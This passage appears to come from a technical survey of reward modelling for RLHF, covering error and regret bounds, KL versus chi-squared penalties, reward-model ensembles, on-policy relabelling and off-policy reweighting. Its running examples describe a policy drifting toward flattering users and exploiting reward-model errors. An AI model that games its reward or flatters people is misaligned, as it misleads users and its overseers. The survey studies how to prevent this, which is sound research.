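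Lee and colleagues assume that the true reward has the form $f^*(x,y)+b^*(x)$, where $f^*$ is one of the candidate reward models and $b^*$ can be any function of the prompt. The data contain $N_x$ prompts with $N_a$ responses each, for a total of $N=N_xN_a$ responses. Each response has a bounded rating with zero-mean noise. To ignore errors that depend only on the prompt, they subtract from each error its average over responses drawn from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ for the same prompt. Let $\gamma^2$ be a bound on the mean square of what remains.

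For a finite set $\mathcal F$ of candidates, $\gamma^2$ is at most the following, with probability $1-\delta$ and up to constant factors:

$$\begin{aligned}\text{pointwise:}\quad&2m+\left(\frac{F^2+FR}{N_x}+\frac{s^2}{N}\right)\log\frac{|\mathcal F|}{\delta},\\ \text{pairwise:}\quad&\left(\frac{F^2}{N_x}+\frac{s^2+FR}{N}\right)\log\frac{|\mathcal F|}{\delta}.\end{aligned}$$

Here $F$ is the largest score any candidate gives, $R$ bounds the ratings, $s^2$ bounds the noise variance, and $m$ is the lowest mean squared error any candidate can achieve. In the example, $m$ is 0.0144 because length alone can't account for the users' moods. The pointwise bound therefore stays above 0.0288 however large the log is. The pairwise bound has no such term and tends to zero as the number of prompts grows.

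Lee and colleagues then turn both results into regret bounds:

$$\text{greedy policy: }\;2\gamma\sqrt{C_{\mathcal F}-1},\qquad\text{pessimistic policy: }\;2\gamma\sqrt{C(\pi^*)-1}.$$

$C_{\mathcal F}$ is the average over prompts of $1/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)$, where $y$ is the rarest response that some candidate would rank first. These bounds are sharper than the earlier ones because they ignore errors that can't affect the policy. For the reward model that halves the rewards 0.6 and 0.5, with data that contain both responses equally often, the true regret is zero. The earlier argument bounds it by 0.78 and the new one by 0.05. In some cases, the greedy policy provably has constant regret after pointwise training and, with probability approaching 1, zero regret after pairwise training.

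For linear reward models, Lee and colleagues find that neither the pairwise method, which learns gaps, nor the pointwise method is always better. If $b^*$ is zero and the data rarely contain a good and a bad response to the same prompt, the pointwise method can learn by comparing ratings across prompts, while the pairwise method has few such pairs to learn from. In their simulations, the pointwise method did better in that situation, and the pairwise method overtook it as $b^*$ grew.

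They also tested linear scorers on a language model's internal representations of its responses to 1,000 prompts, with three public reward models supplying the ratings. With at least 64 rated responses per training prompt, the pairwise method had significantly lower regret for all three. With 512, it reduced regret by 9.7% to 24.0%. A chat log usually has one response per prompt, so it contains no pairs unless the chatbot offers several drafts or the user asks for another answer. The theorems also assume that every response has a rating. If whether users like a response affects whether they rate it, the gaps will be wrong too.

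### KL and chi-squared penalties

An exact pessimistic policy is hard to compute for a language model because the developer would need to know $\varepsilon$ and evaluate $C(\pi)$ for every candidate policy. Most developers already use a KL penalty, and Zhu and colleagues argue that their theory justifies this because the penalty keeps the policy within the region that the data cover. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that the penalty is too weak to do this.

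The KL divergence averages the logarithm of $\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, whereas the possible error grows with the square root of the average ratio. If one in a thousand of the reference policy's responses flatters the user, a policy that always flatters has a KL divergence of 6.9 nats. If only one in a million does, the divergence doubles to 13.8 nats, but the possible error for a given $\varepsilon$ is 32 times as large.

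They propose penalising the *chi-squared divergence*, which is half of $C(\pi)-1$. Setting the derivative of the penalised reward to zero gives

$$\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}=\max\left\{0,\ \frac{\hat r(x,y)-\lambda(x)}{\beta}\right\},$$

where $\lambda(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. A response's probability now grows linearly with its estimated reward instead of exponentially. Here is the share of flattering responses in the earlier example.

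| $\beta$ | KL penalty | Chi-squared penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.9% | 0.3% |
| 0.1 | 8% | 0.5% |
| 0.05 | 89% | 1.0% |

The same $\beta$ doesn't make the two penalties equally strong, and a developer could avoid the problem with a large enough KL penalty. But with KL, halving $\beta$ once takes the policy from occasional to almost constant flattery. The chi-squared penalty also has a drawback, since it limits a rare response that really is excellent as much as an equally rare flattering one.

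Their method, χPO, changes one line of DPO to include this penalty. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the amount of data it needs depends on the coverage of the policy it is compared with, not of every possible policy. They also prove that no method can achieve this dependence for arbitrary preferences, which can include cases where people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

A developer can apply the same penalty without training the policy. Huang, Block and colleagues show that in best-of-$n$ sampling, the true reward can fall once $n$ is too large. Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, samples many responses and accepts each with a probability based on the formula above. In tests on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, accuracy rose and then fell with best-of-$n$ as $n$ grew, but didn't fall with InferenceTimePessimism.

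### Lower estimates from ensembles

Another way to approximate pessimism is to train several reward models from different random starting points and use their lowest score. Suppose five models score a flattering response at 0.95, 0.90, 0.60, 0.35 and 0.20, and all score an ordinary one between 0.48 and 0.52. The flattering response has the higher average, 0.60 to about 0.50, but the ordinary response has the higher minimum, 0.48 to 0.20. Using the lowest score works only if the models disagree where they are wrong. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) reports that ensembles mitigate reward hacking but don't eliminate it.

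Implicit feedback poses a more basic problem. Reward models trained on the same copies with the same wrong propensities will make the same error, so their disagreement reflects the variance of the estimate but not the bias from a wrong feedback model.

A developer could extend pessimism to this bias by including models trained under different assumptions about propensity. Suppose users copy answer A 12% of the time and answer B 10% of the time, and the propensity could be between 15% and 60% for A and between 15% and 20% for B. Dividing each copy rate by its propensity gives a liking rate between 20% and 80% for A and between 50% and 67% for B. A pessimistic policy would choose B despite its lower copy rate, because B's lowest possible liking rate is higher. The guarantee depends on the assumed ranges containing the true propensities, but if the ranges are very wide, the policy will hardly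 change.

### Fresh labels on the policy's own responses

The most direct remedy is to collect new labels on responses from the current policy. If half of the training data come from that policy, no response can be more than twice as likely under the policy as in the data, so the policy's coverage coefficient is at most 2. In the flattery example, once the policy flatters 89% of the time, 100 randomly sampled new responses will contain about 89 flattering ones, compared with an average of 0.1 per 100 in the old log. Further training changes the policy again, so the developer has to repeat the process.

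In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how such data affect a reward model. They used another reward model, ArmoRM, as the ground truth. For some training prompts, they replaced existing pairs of responses with pairs that the policy generated before reinforcement learning. *Accuracy* in the table is the share of pairs that the reward model ranks correctly.

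| Prompts with the policy's own responses | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on other responses |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.587 | 0.762 |
| 50% | 0.640 | 0.758 |
| 75% | 0.656 | 0.732 |
| 100% | 0.660 | 0.630 |

Replacing half of the data brought most of the benefit with almost no loss elsewhere. A high score on a standard benchmark, whose responses come from other models, may therefore be weak evidence of how well a reward model ranks the policy's own responses.

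A company with a popular chatbot gets new responses and new copies at no extra cost. But the propensities are unknown and may change with the policy's style, so the company still needs some explicit labels.

### Reweighting the old labels

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, try to get some of this benefit without new labels. They point out that a reward model too simple to match human preferences everywhere has to trade accuracy on some responses for accuracy on others. Standard training finds the best trade-off for responses from the original policy $\pi_1$, but a different one would be better after the policy has changed to $\pi_i$. Standard training won't find it even with unlimited data from $\pi_1$, so the usual estimate is inconsistent for the current policy.

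Their method, off-policy corrected reward modelling (OCRM), trains the policy for a while, then retrains the reward model on the old comparisons with the weights

$$w=\frac{\pi_i(y_w|x)\,\pi_i(y_l|x)}{\pi_1(y_w|x)\,\pi_1(y_l|x)}.$$

This is inverse propensity weighting again, with the old policy's probabilities as the known propensities. The weighted loss is an unbiased estimate of the loss on pairs from the current policy. Ackermann and colleagues prove a bound on how far the retrained model's expected loss can exceed the lowest achievable loss. The bound shrinks with more comparisons but is proportional to the largest possible weight. They say this result doesn't guarantee convergence to the best policy.

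With long responses, that weight can be extremely large. If the new policy is 2.3 million times as likely as the old one to write each response in a pair, the pair's weight is about 5 trillion. In their language model experiments, Ackermann and colleagues therefore raised the weights to the power 0.001, among other adjustments, which turns 5 trillion into 1.03. This controls the variance but removes most of the correction.

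OCRM outperformed standard PPO in tests that used a larger reward model in place of human judges. On summaries of Reddit posts, a small Pythia model trained with three rounds of OCRM beat the reference summary 73.6% of the time, compared with 62.9% for standard PPO. On a chatbot dataset, the win rate rose less, from 21.3% to 24.5%. An ablation suggests that reweighting was not the main reason for the improvement.

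| Version, one run each | Win rate |
|---|---|
| PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO, with part of the optimiser reset | 60.0% |
| PPO, with the KL penalty measured from a more recent policy | 67.5% |
| OCRM, two rounds | 68.6% |
| OCRM, three rounds | 71.7% |

OCRM also measures the KL penalty from the most recent policy instead of the original one. That change alone accounts for 7.9 of the 9 points gained with two rounds. Standard PPO improved with a weaker KL penalty but didn't match OCRM. Stronger weights didn't help. With the other settings unchanged, raising the weights' power from 0.001 to 0.01 left the win rate at 74.3%, and raising it to 0.03 lowered the win rate to 72.2%.

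### When an accurate reward model teaches slowly

Even a reward model that ranks every pair correctly may not improve the policy much in a realistic amount of training. Policy gradient algorithms make a response more likely in proportion to how far its reward is above the average for that prompt. If the responses the policy tends to generate get nearly the same reward, each update is tiny.

Razin and colleagues make this precise with the *reward variance*, the variance of the scores over the policy's own responses to a prompt. They prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the reward variance to the power −1/3, so cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes this minimum time 10 times as long. This bound holds for the true reward as well as the estimated one, however accurate the reward model is. For a simplified policy with a separate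 parameter for each response, they also show that training can be arbitrarily slow with a perfectly accurate reward model but fast with one that ranks almost every pair wrongly. Training with the inaccurate model is fast because it gives one good response a much higher score than all the others.

One experiment with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model tested a reward model made by compressing the gaps between true rewards without changing any rankings. This reward model was perfectly accurate but had a reward variance of only 0.11. Training with it raised the true reward significantly more slowly than training with learned reward models that ranked only 59% to 66% of the policy's pairs correctly but had variances of 0.31 to 0.63. For the first couple of epochs, one of the learned models even worked better than the true reward, which had a variance of 0.26. With longer training, the learned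 models' advantage faded, and the true reward could start to fall. After one epoch, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses. The negative correlation is partly due to including the compressed model. An average of variance and accuracy had the strongest correlation with the gain, at 0.94.

Razin and colleagues put all the reward models on the same overall scale, so differences in units alone don't explain this. A reward model's scores can be widely spread overall and still barely separate the responses that a particular policy generates. For the same reason, the best reward model for one policy may be a poor choice for another. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the size of the gaps between scores doesn't matter, and a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal.

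An uncorrected copy log can cause the same slowdown. If every response has a propensity of 0.05, the scores are in the right order but have only 1/400 of the proper variance. If all prompts were like this, the minimum training time would be about seven times as long. Dividing each prompt's scores by their standard deviation, as GRPO does, restores the size of the gaps between scores but magnifies the noise by the same factor.

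### The guarantees compared

The table lists the guarantees from weakest to strongest in terms of what they imply for the policy.

| Guarantee | What it implies for the policy | Whether the developer can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Unbiased loss for a fixed reward model | Nothing by itself | Not from the log alone, since it depends on the feedback model |
| Consistency | Correct rewards in the limit for responses that keep appearing in the data, but no limit on regret for a log of a given size | Not from the log alone |
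| Small average error on logged responses | Low regret if the policy stays close to the logged responses | Yes, with explicit labels for a random sample of the log |
| Correct gaps between responses to the same prompt | The right choice among those responses, though learning is slow if the gaps are compressed | Yes, with comparisons by users, which must include the policy's new responses |
| Coverage-aware regret bound with pessimism | Low regret compared with any policy that the data cover well | Partly: labels can estimate the error and known policy probabilities the coverage, but rare, enormous ratios make coverage hard to estimate for long responses |
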